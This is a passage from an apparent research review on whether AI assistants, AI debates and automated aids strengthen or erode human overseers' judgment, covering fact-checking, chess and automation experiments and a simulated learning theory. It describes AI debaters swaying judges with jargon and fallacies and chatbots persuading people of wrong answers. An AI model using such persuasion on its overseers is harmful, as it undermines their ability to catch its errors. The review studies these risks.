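The numbers give little support for this. The two percentages come from different questions, and everyone who answered the second had already read a debate, so some of the rise could be because the second question was easier. The 58.4% is also not significantly better than guessing. The published p-value is 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, and it would be about 0.14 without the correction.

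Carro and colleagues' main argument is that people did about as well on the new subtopic (58.4%) as other people did on the one they had read about (57.6%). But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points. Debate had raised accuracy on the original question by 16 points, so the data are compatible with most of that benefit disappearing when the question changed. Showing that the two scores were equivalent would take an equivalence test and many more people.

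Even if the improvement is real, it could come from a new belief about the topic rather than better judgment. Carro and colleagues wrote the questions so that, on every subtopic, the true general statement points to the true answer and the false one points to the false answer. In the debate about American policy, one side mentions that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A reader who believes this learns that commercial supersonic flights existed, and can then guess, without weighing any arguments, that the accident in 2000 involved one.

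The scores of people with different starting beliefs fit this explanation. Those who had believed the true general statement scored 73.2% on the first question and 70.7% on the new one. The whole improvement came from people who had believed the false statement and so had a fact to learn. Their score rose from 31.3% to 47.9%.

In a version of the experiment with AI judges, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief, had it read the debate, and asked it about the new subtopic. It was right 96.5% of the time with the true belief and 5.6% of the time with the false one. General and specific beliefs were less closely linked in people, matching only about two-thirds of the time before the debate. But anyone who changed their mind about the general statement still had a good clue to the answer about the new subtopic.

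As with Colin and the fake photograph of a riot, people may have reached a truer belief without becoming better judges. To test whether debates improve judgment, researchers would have to switch to an unrelated topic, perhaps by having people read debates about supersonic aircraft and then judge claims about black holes. They would also have to wait before testing people, since everyone in this experiment answered the new question straight after the debate. A comparison group could read a short factual article about supersonic aircraft instead, to show whether debates help more than the facts alone.

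People who judge debates have things to learn, but judging one debate probably wouldn't teach them much. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used devices such as jargon, padding or logical fallacies, verdicts shifted towards it by an average of 8.6 percentage points. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the shift didn't come from its being right. Each person judged only one debate after a practice round, so the experiment can't show whether experience makes people harder to sway.

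### Which kind of help worked

Raters got much more practice in the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, where each judged dozens of AI-written sentences. The researchers aimed for higher accuracy than either unaided people or the AI checker, which was right 87.7% of the time, by giving people only the sentences the AI was unsure about.

They had the AI rate each sentence up to 50 times and took the share of ratings that agreed as its confidence. When 62% or fewer agreed, they used the majority vote of human raters instead. This raised accuracy to 89.3% when the raters worked unaided and to 91.3% when they could see the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict.

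The researchers chose that form of help after comparing nine forms, each with a separate group of about 70 people. The table shows results for some of the nine on the 280 sentences with low AI confidence.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | | |
| Search results | 68.7% | None detected | None detected |
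| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | Better | None detected |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Better | Worse |
| Two full AI outputs, one for each side | 64.9% | None detected | None detected |

Only search results with evidence produced a significant overall improvement. Warnings that the assistant could be misleading didn't stop its reasoning and verdicts from misleading people when it was wrong, and neither did a bonus equal to an hour's pay for raters who got at least 80% right.

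*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right but did not significantly improve it when the AI was wrong.

The one-round debate in the last row of the table did not help raters, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants improved. But the two debates were very different. Jain and colleagues had not trained their model to argue for both sides, and raters had to read about twice as much text as in any other condition, so they may have ignored it. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words and gave each participant only one debate.

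### The raters who improved

Jain and colleagues then ran a third wave of experiments with the same pool of raters, and found that people had become much better without help. Individual raters' scores across the three waves were as follows. (The gaps are combinations the researchers didn't test or for which they give no comparable figure.)

| Wave | All sentences, no help | Low-confidence sentences, no help | Low-confidence, with evidence | Low-confidence, with the AI's full output |
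|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | | | |
| Second | | 67.3% | 73.3% | No significant difference from no help |
| Third | 82.7% | 74.1% | No significant difference from no help | 70.0% |

By the third wave, the evidence that had helped before no longer made a detectable difference. Raters shown the full output, which included the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, now did significantly worse than raters without it.

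The full output may not have become more misleading. In the second wave, people scored 69.8% with a version that left out the confidence scores, almost the same as the 70.0% in the third, but how well they did without help had changed. Perhaps seeing the AI's verdict kept people near the same level, regardless of how well they could by then have done alone.

The improvement also means that practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3% with unaided raters to 91.3% with raters who saw evidence. The unaided votes came from the first wave, while the votes with evidence came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before, so those raters had more practice. In the third wave, when both groups came from the practised pool, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed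 to the earlier result.

(These later votes used fewer ratings per sentence, which tends to make a majority less accurate, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.)

### Was it the practice or the assistant?

In the third wave, raters working unaided did about as well as earlier raters had done with an assistant that found evidence for them. If using the assistant caused this improvement, Salomon and colleagues would call it an effect *of* the technology. But some of these raters may have worked alone in the first wave, and others may have used any of the nine kinds of assistance in the second. Some had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Jain and colleagues report one average for all of them, so the improvement could have come from practice with the assistant, practice without it, or both.

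The average may have risen without any rater improving. Raters chose whether to come back, and those who were good at the task may have been more likely to do so, which would raise the average.

People may also have been taking more time. Raters got through about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and 13 in the third, although the third-wave figure includes groups whose assistance slowed them down. An experiment alongside the second wave provides some evidence against this explanation. The accuracy bonus also slowed unaided raters down, but their accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance.

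Hidden AI use is another possibility. The raters worked online and did their own web research, so by a later wave some could have been consulting a chatbot or seeing AI answers in their search results.

Memory can mostly be ruled out as an explanation. The third wave reused the same 1,918 sentences, but a typical first-wave rater had seen only 42 of them, about one in 46. Even remembering those perfectly would account for very little of the improvement.

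The improvement in majority votes is harder to judge than the improvement in individual scores, because the paper gives two different figures for majority accuracy in the first wave, 80.6% and 84.7%. The figure for the third wave is 85.8%. If 84.7% is right, the majority improved by only 1.1 percentage points. That could mean that individuals made fewer careless mistakes, which a vote would have cancelled out anyway, but did not get much better at the hard cases.

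### Why an unaided group has to run at the same time

The third wave shows that using an old baseline can reverse the result. Raters who saw the AI's full output got 70.0% of the low-confidence sentences right. That was about 3 points better than the unaided raters from the second wave (67.3%), but about 4 points worse than the unaided raters working at the same time (74.1%). A company using the second-wave baseline might therefore keep an assistant that it would drop if it used the concurrent one.

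Jain and colleagues avoided this mistake by running a new unaided group alongside the assisted ones. An employer could easily make it by measuring its raters once, introducing an assistant and never measuring unaided performance again. The employer would then credit the assistant with everything the raters learned in the meantime, and wouldn't notice if the assistant started to hold them back.

Comparing aided raters with a group working unaided at the same time shows the assistant's current effect on raters. To estimate an Epistemic Transfer Effect, the researchers would also have had to keep some raters working with the assistant and others without it for the whole period.

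The second wave nearly provided the first half of such a study. The researchers had split the pool into ten separate groups, one of which worked without AI. But they opened the later rounds to everyone, so a rater who had worked alone could then spend an hour with the assistant, and one who had used the assistant could then work alone.

Their records might still provide a rough answer. Someone could use them to compare unaided third-wave raters who had worked alone in the second wave with those who had used the assistant. If half of the roughly 70 people who had worked alone came back and rated 28 sentences each, they would produce about 1,000 ratings. The margin of error would be around 3 points at best, and probably wider, because one person's ratings resemble each other. Differences between the groups could also reflect what people had done between the waves or who chose to return, so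 the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect.

### Learning from a system that is better than anyone

In fact-checking, unaided raters still did better than the AI on the sentences that were hard for the AI. Overseers may one day have to judge systems that are better than they are at everything that matters in the task. Chess machines have been that much better than human players for decades, and one small study tested whether the best players could learn something from a stronger machine and then use it unaided.

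Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns, which they call concepts, that explained why it preferred one line of play to another. They kept only the concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because these didn't appear to be distinctive of AlphaZero's games rather than human ones.

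The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated, but no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts, without AlphaZero's help.

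| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct on new positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 51** |

All four students improved, and the group's score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. They were tested without help on new items, which most oversight experiments don't do, and they had very little left to learn from other humans.

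The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, the published counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.3.

The study also had no control group, so it can't show that the concepts caused the improvement. The grandmasters may have warmed up, or happened to get easier positions the second time. The researchers divided the positions at random, but with only four per concept, luck could still make a big difference. The grandmasters may also have learned that the answer was usually a strange-looking move, and looked for one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think that players at this level already search for such moves routinely.

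The AlphaZero study included a control for its machine student but not for its human players. A weaker version of AlphaZero improved much more from examples of a concept than from random positions taken from AlphaZero's games. A similar group of human players could have studied random positions with AlphaZero's solutions, and another could have solved the same number of puzzles without seeing any solutions. The Othello experiment by Li and colleagues included people who practised without any help.

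The chess study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That standard is reasonable in chess, because a program that beats everyone must be choosing good moves. But the study therefore measured whether people came to agree with a stronger system, whereas an overseer has to know when to disagree with it. If AlphaZero had a systematic weakness, a grandmaster who learned the same weakness would have scored higher, just as Colin does when experts write the answer key with the same assistant he copies.

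Still, a machine may be able to teach the best human players something they can use without it, which is encouraging. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants designed to teach raters over time as well as help with the sentence on the screen. To be useful for oversight, those assistants would have to teach people to catch errors, including the assistants' own.

### The comparison that is still missing

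None of these studies had people practise checking AI output with an AI assistant, then tested them alone after a delay and compared them with people who had practised the same task without one.

Trattner says that his theory of how checking becomes lasting skill doesn't cover everyday oversight either. In his model, people get an explanation after every claim, which gives them the knowledge they need to check the next one. A professional rater may never find out that the assistant got a sentence wrong, and so may keep approving the same kind of mistake. The model also assumes that people's existing skills stay fixed, so it can't predict whether an experienced fact-checker would slowly lose them.

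## Why would help build judgment in one case and erode it in another?

People who could get answers to fraction problems from a chatbot did worse once they lost access to it, while people who read an AI explanation and had to work out the answer themselves learned from the explanation. Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, published in October 2026, offers one reason for both results. According to the theory, people keep the ability to judge mainly by checking evidence themselves, and they check less when the assistant seems more reliable. Trattner has simulated the theory, but nobody has tested it on people yet.

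The theory covers only situations where someone judges a claim against supplied evidence, with an assistant's verdict available, and then always reads a correct explanation from another source. The explanation states the rule that decides the case. For the sports-drink claim, the rule is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied.

A check is an attempt to apply that rule before reading the explanation, even if the attempt gives the wrong answer. Colin copies the correct verdict without trying to apply the rule, so he has not checked.

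### How trust affects checking

People start with what they hear about the assistant and revise it as they see verdicts turn out right or wrong:

perceived reliability = (*κρ*₀ + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*)

Here *ρ*₀ is the reliability stated at the start, *n* is the number of verdicts seen so far, and *m* is the number of those that proved right. The weight *κ* is the number of verdicts the stated reliability counts as.

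A warning about an assistant's errors wears off if the errors never appear. Suppose researchers tell Colin that the assistant is right 80% of the time, and he treats this as if he had already seen 10 verdicts, 8 of them right. After 20 correct verdicts, his estimate rises to (8 + 20) / (10 + 20), or 0.93. If 4 of the 20 had been wrong, his estimate would have stayed at 0.80.

The estimate then affects whether he checks:

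probability of a check = *T* + (1 − *T*) × *h*

*T* is 1 for a task that requires checking, such as the flip question about which change to the trial would matter, and 0 for a task that Colin can complete by copying the verdict. The probability *h* falls as the assistant seems more reliable or checking takes more effort, and rises with Colin's confidence in his ability to evaluate evidence. When *T* is 1, Colin checks with probability 1, whatever he thinks of the assistant.

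### How checks become lasting skill

Each check adds a memory trace to the rule. The rule's strength at any later time is

strength = ln(*e*^*β* + Σ *w* × age^(−*d*))

where *β* is its strength before practice and the sum runs over all the traces. A check has a weight *w* of 1, and an explanation read without a check has a much smaller weight, between 0 and 0.3 in Trattner's main simulations. The stronger the rule, the more likely the person is to recognise that a new claim calls for it.

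The exponent *d* controls how quickly people forget. If it is 0.3, a trace's contribution falls by about 19% each time its age doubles, so people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Traces also fade faster if the rule was already strong when the person practised it, which makes cramming inefficient. In simulations with the flip question, three sessions a week apart left people 1.6 points better after 90 days than the same practice in one session.

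### The accuracy paradox

The equations imply that a flawless assistant may teach people less than one they know to be fallible. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox.

Suppose, using made-up values, that people check 12% of the time when they believe the assistant is perfect, 27% when they believe it is 90% reliable, and 50% when they believe it is 80% reliable. If they give the opening statement the weight of 10 verdicts, the equations produce these numbers of checks over 20 claims.

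| Assistant | Verdict can be copied | Task requires a check |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, and people know it | 2.4 | 20 |
| Always right, but people hear that it is 80% reliable | 6.0 | 20 |
| 80% reliable, and people know it (every fifth verdict wrong) | 8.9 | 20 |

The assistants in the top two rows give identical verdicts, and people read identical explanations afterwards. The warning alone more than doubles the number of checks. Real errors lead to still more checks because they stop people's doubts from fading. In the last column, the difference between the assistants disappears, and the theory predicts that the difference in later judgment will too.

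Trattner simulated 1,000 combinations of parameter values and tested the simulated people 90 days after practice. Compared with practice in which people could copy from an assistant they believed was perfect, falsely warning them that the assistant made errors raised later accuracy by a median of 2.4 points, using an assistant that did make errors raised it by 3.6, and requiring them to check raised it by 5.8. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence that people learn this way. The gains nearly vanish if reading an explanation teaches almost as much as checking.

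Even if the paradox is real, it isn't a reason to build worse assistants. In the simulations, requiring a check taught more than making the assistant err, and it didn't give anyone wrong advice.

### What else could explain the same result?

If a warning did improve later judgment, there could be reasons other than extra checking. People who doubt the assistant might examine the evidence more deeply when they check, read the explanation more carefully, or remember a correction better because the error surprised them. Trattner's theory rules these out by assuming that people learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it, which he calls the theory's riskiest assumption.

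| Explanation | Warning helps when people can copy | Warning helps when everyone must check | Real errors help when everyone must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn from checks, whatever prompts them | Yes | No | No |
| Doubt also deepens checking or improves use of feedback | Yes | Slightly | Slightly |
| People learn only from seeing wrong verdicts corrected | No | No | Yes |
| Explanations teach just as much without a check | No | No | No |

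The most useful comparison is therefore between two groups who both have to check the assistant's work, which is always right. Researchers tell one group that the assistant is always right and the other that it sometimes errs. If the warned group judges better months later, doubt must improve judgment in some way besides prompting people to check.

Real errors would make this comparison harder to interpret. After a correct verdict, someone answering the flip question already knows the right response and only has to find the feature that decides it. After a wrong verdict, they first have to find the mistake, so any extra learning could come from that extra work.

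A warning could also make people more cautious without teaching them anything. They would then do better on claims they should reject or leave open, and worse on claims the evidence supports. In one simulation, a moderate rise in caution lowered scores on supported claims by about 10 points and raised them by about 4 on each of the other kinds. The final test therefore needs plenty of supported claims. It should also include claims that require a rule nobody practised, since caution would affect those too.

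### Why the test needs so many people

To support the theory, researchers would need an equivalence test showing that the warning makes no meaningful difference when everyone checks. How many participants this takes depends on how much scores vary. Simulated scores on an 18-claim test had a standard deviation of about 11 points.

With 530 people per group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and its 90% interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the estimate. The whole interval lies between −2 and +2 only if the estimate is within about 0.9 points of zero. If the true difference is zero, that happens about 80% of the time, which is the usual target.

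A margin of 1 point needs about 2,100 people per group, because the standard error has to be half as large as for the wider margin. The main design has four groups, because researchers also need to show that the warning helps when people can copy. The study therefore needs about 2,100 people in total for the wider margin and 8,400 for the narrower one. If a third of them failed to return months later, it would have to start with about 800 people per group for the wider margin or 3,150 for the narrower one.

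Even the larger study might not settle the question. In Trattner's simulations, when everyone had to check, the warned group ended up only 0.9 points ahead even if doubt doubled what people learned from each check and explanation. That difference falls within a 1-point margin. It was small because people had already practised each rule eight times, so doubt could add little. Cutting practice to three claims per rule raised the difference to 2.2 points, so a shorter course would make a better test.

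### What existing experiments suggest

An older experiment on automation fits the general idea well. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Most of them worked with an automated aid for two hours and then without it. Some students' aids only diagnosed faults, or diagnosed them and recommended what to do. Other students' aids also carried out the work, including keeping the oxygen level stable during repairs.

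Once the aid was gone, all the groups that had used it diagnosed faults about as accurately as before, and faster. They had continued to practise diagnosis while using the aid, opening over 90% of the readings they needed to verify its conclusions. But only the students who had kept the oxygen stable themselves got better at that task. Those whose aid had done it for them did slightly worse than at the start. The groups had only 14 people each, and Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence of lost skill as weak. They also tested everyone the same day, so the experiment did not measure retention over months.

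The claim that doubt leads to checking has more support, at least when people have seen the errors themselves. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier experiment with a similar simulation, in which people who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail.

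In Bahner and colleagues' experiment with 23 people, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in one group's training. That group later looked at the system's readings more often when there was no alarm (19 times a minute, versus 14 for the others). When the aid next missed a fault, 18% of them overlooked it, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did, and about three-quarters of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People may come to doubt only the function they have seen fail, whereas Trattner's equation gives an assistant a single level of reliability.

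These results are less encouraging for the prediction that a warning alone improves learning, because the comparison groups had received warnings too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent people from following automated aids uncritically. Trattner considers the benefit of a warning his riskiest prediction about which group will do better. But his warning would state a specific error rate, which people might take more seriously than a general caution.

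Warnings about particular answers may work better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one display flagged how uncertain the AI was about its whole answer. People reported searching the internet for 51% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. Without flags, people did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones, in the statistical sense.

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, with 88 students, supports Trattner's belief equation but counts against the other equation. After one wrong diagnosis, it took about 20 correct ones for trust to recover. The belief equation gives a similar figure. If someone thinks an aid is 95% reliable, it takes 0.95/0.05, or 19, correct verdicts to offset one error.

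Checking should then have declined as trust recovered, but it didn't. In the groups that worked longest with the aid, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap lasted throughout the session. The failure may have created a habit. These students had also learned the checking procedure in training, and everyone checked so much that there was little room for a difference.

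### Does judging first help?

Asking people for a judgment before they see the advice is another way to prompt checking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it alongside two other ways of making people think. One made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and the other made them click to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time.

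| When the AI was wrong | Followed its choice of ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three designs to prompt thinking | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | | 49% |

The three designs reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and people using them still did much worse than people without AI. The designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two. The designs also didn't improve accuracy across all the meals compared with showing the suggestion immediately.

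Both groups that used the AI had it until the end of the task, so the experiment didn't test what people retained. Studies that did test learning are less encouraging. Gajos and Mamykina found that judging first taught people no more than hearing whether they were right. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, people who chose first learned no more than people who immediately saw the AI's choice contrasted with a likely mistake.

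Trattner argues that his theory does not cover the meal result. The theory requires an independent explanation after people learn whether they were right, but here the AI gave the explanation with its recommendation, before they knew. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the theory without direct support from the existing experiments in which people judge first.

### Hints, tutors and fallible helpers

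In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who mostly asked the chatbot for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the pretest. People who asked for hints scored 5 points higher. This pattern is what we would expect if people learn by doing the work themselves, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

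Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned which students got a chatbot that gave hints, but that chatbot also contained guidance from teachers. Extra checking may therefore not be the only reason it avoided most of the harm.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared ways of responding to students' mistakes. Explanations didn't reliably teach more than showing the correct answer, which fits Trattner's assumption that reading an explanation teaches little by itself. Students learned more when an AI tutor responded to each error with questions that guided them back to the right answer, but they also spent nearly twice as long practising. Learning may depend on what people do with feedback after an attempt as well as on whether they made one, and Trattner's theory deliberately holds feedback constant.

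In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) had students discuss physics misconceptions with a deliberately fallible AI "peer", after telling them that it could get up to 40% of questions wrong. These students scored 10.5 percentage points higher on the final test than students who had discussed the history of physics with an AI. But the experiment doesn't directly test the paradox, because no group had a flawless physics assistant. The students with the fallible peer may have learned more simply because they had talked about the relevant physics.

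### Why records of checking can't prove the theory

People sometimes open evidence without examining it, so recording who opens it and whether they judge better later may not show whether checking helps. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

The second experiment helps explain how this happens. Five people opened all the readings needed to check a wrong diagnosis, which would count as checking in a log, and still followed it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of the five couldn't report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low.

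The time people spend on each reading may be a better sign. In the first experiment, people who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis slowed down compared with when the aid was right, while people who missed it didn't.

Even perfect records of genuine checks wouldn't show that checking caused the learning. Motivated people may both check more and read the explanations more closely, so checking could predict later accuracy even if it taught nothing. Randomly assigning people to different assistants doesn't solve this, because they still choose whether to check. Randomly assigning some people a task that requires a check comes closer, because those people don't make that choice.

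### When nobody reveals the right answer

For oversight, the theory's most important limit is its assumption of correct feedback after every claim, which people who judge advanced AI often lack.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that feedback determined whether people learned how far to trust an assistant. Participants answered difficult two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

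| | Persuaded by a chatbot with a record of being right | Persuaded by a chatbot with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference. Each person had only five conversations, and with more, people might notice a bad assistant on their own. But these chatbots were wrong every time, and an assistant that is wrong once in 20 answers would be much harder to detect.

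Trattner's equation suggests what could go wrong over a longer period. Suppose Colin hears, correctly, that an assistant is 80% reliable, but he gets no feedback and assumes every verdict is right unless he notices a mistake. If he copies 100 verdicts and notices no mistakes, his estimate rises to (8 + 100) / (10 + 100), or 98%. He then checks less, which gives him even fewer chances to notice mistakes. Someone could become more confident in an assistant this way without learning anything about its accuracy, though this goes beyond what Trattner's theory covers and nobody has tested it.

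Checking without feedback may not teach Nadia much either. If she misunderstands a rule, she can misapply it to hundreds of claims, and the mistake can become a habit.

An employer could give reviewers feedback on a sample of items with known answers, including planted errors. This would correct some of their misunderstandings and give them a record of how often the assistant was right. But they could rely on that record for items without known answers only if the assistant was about as accurate on those.
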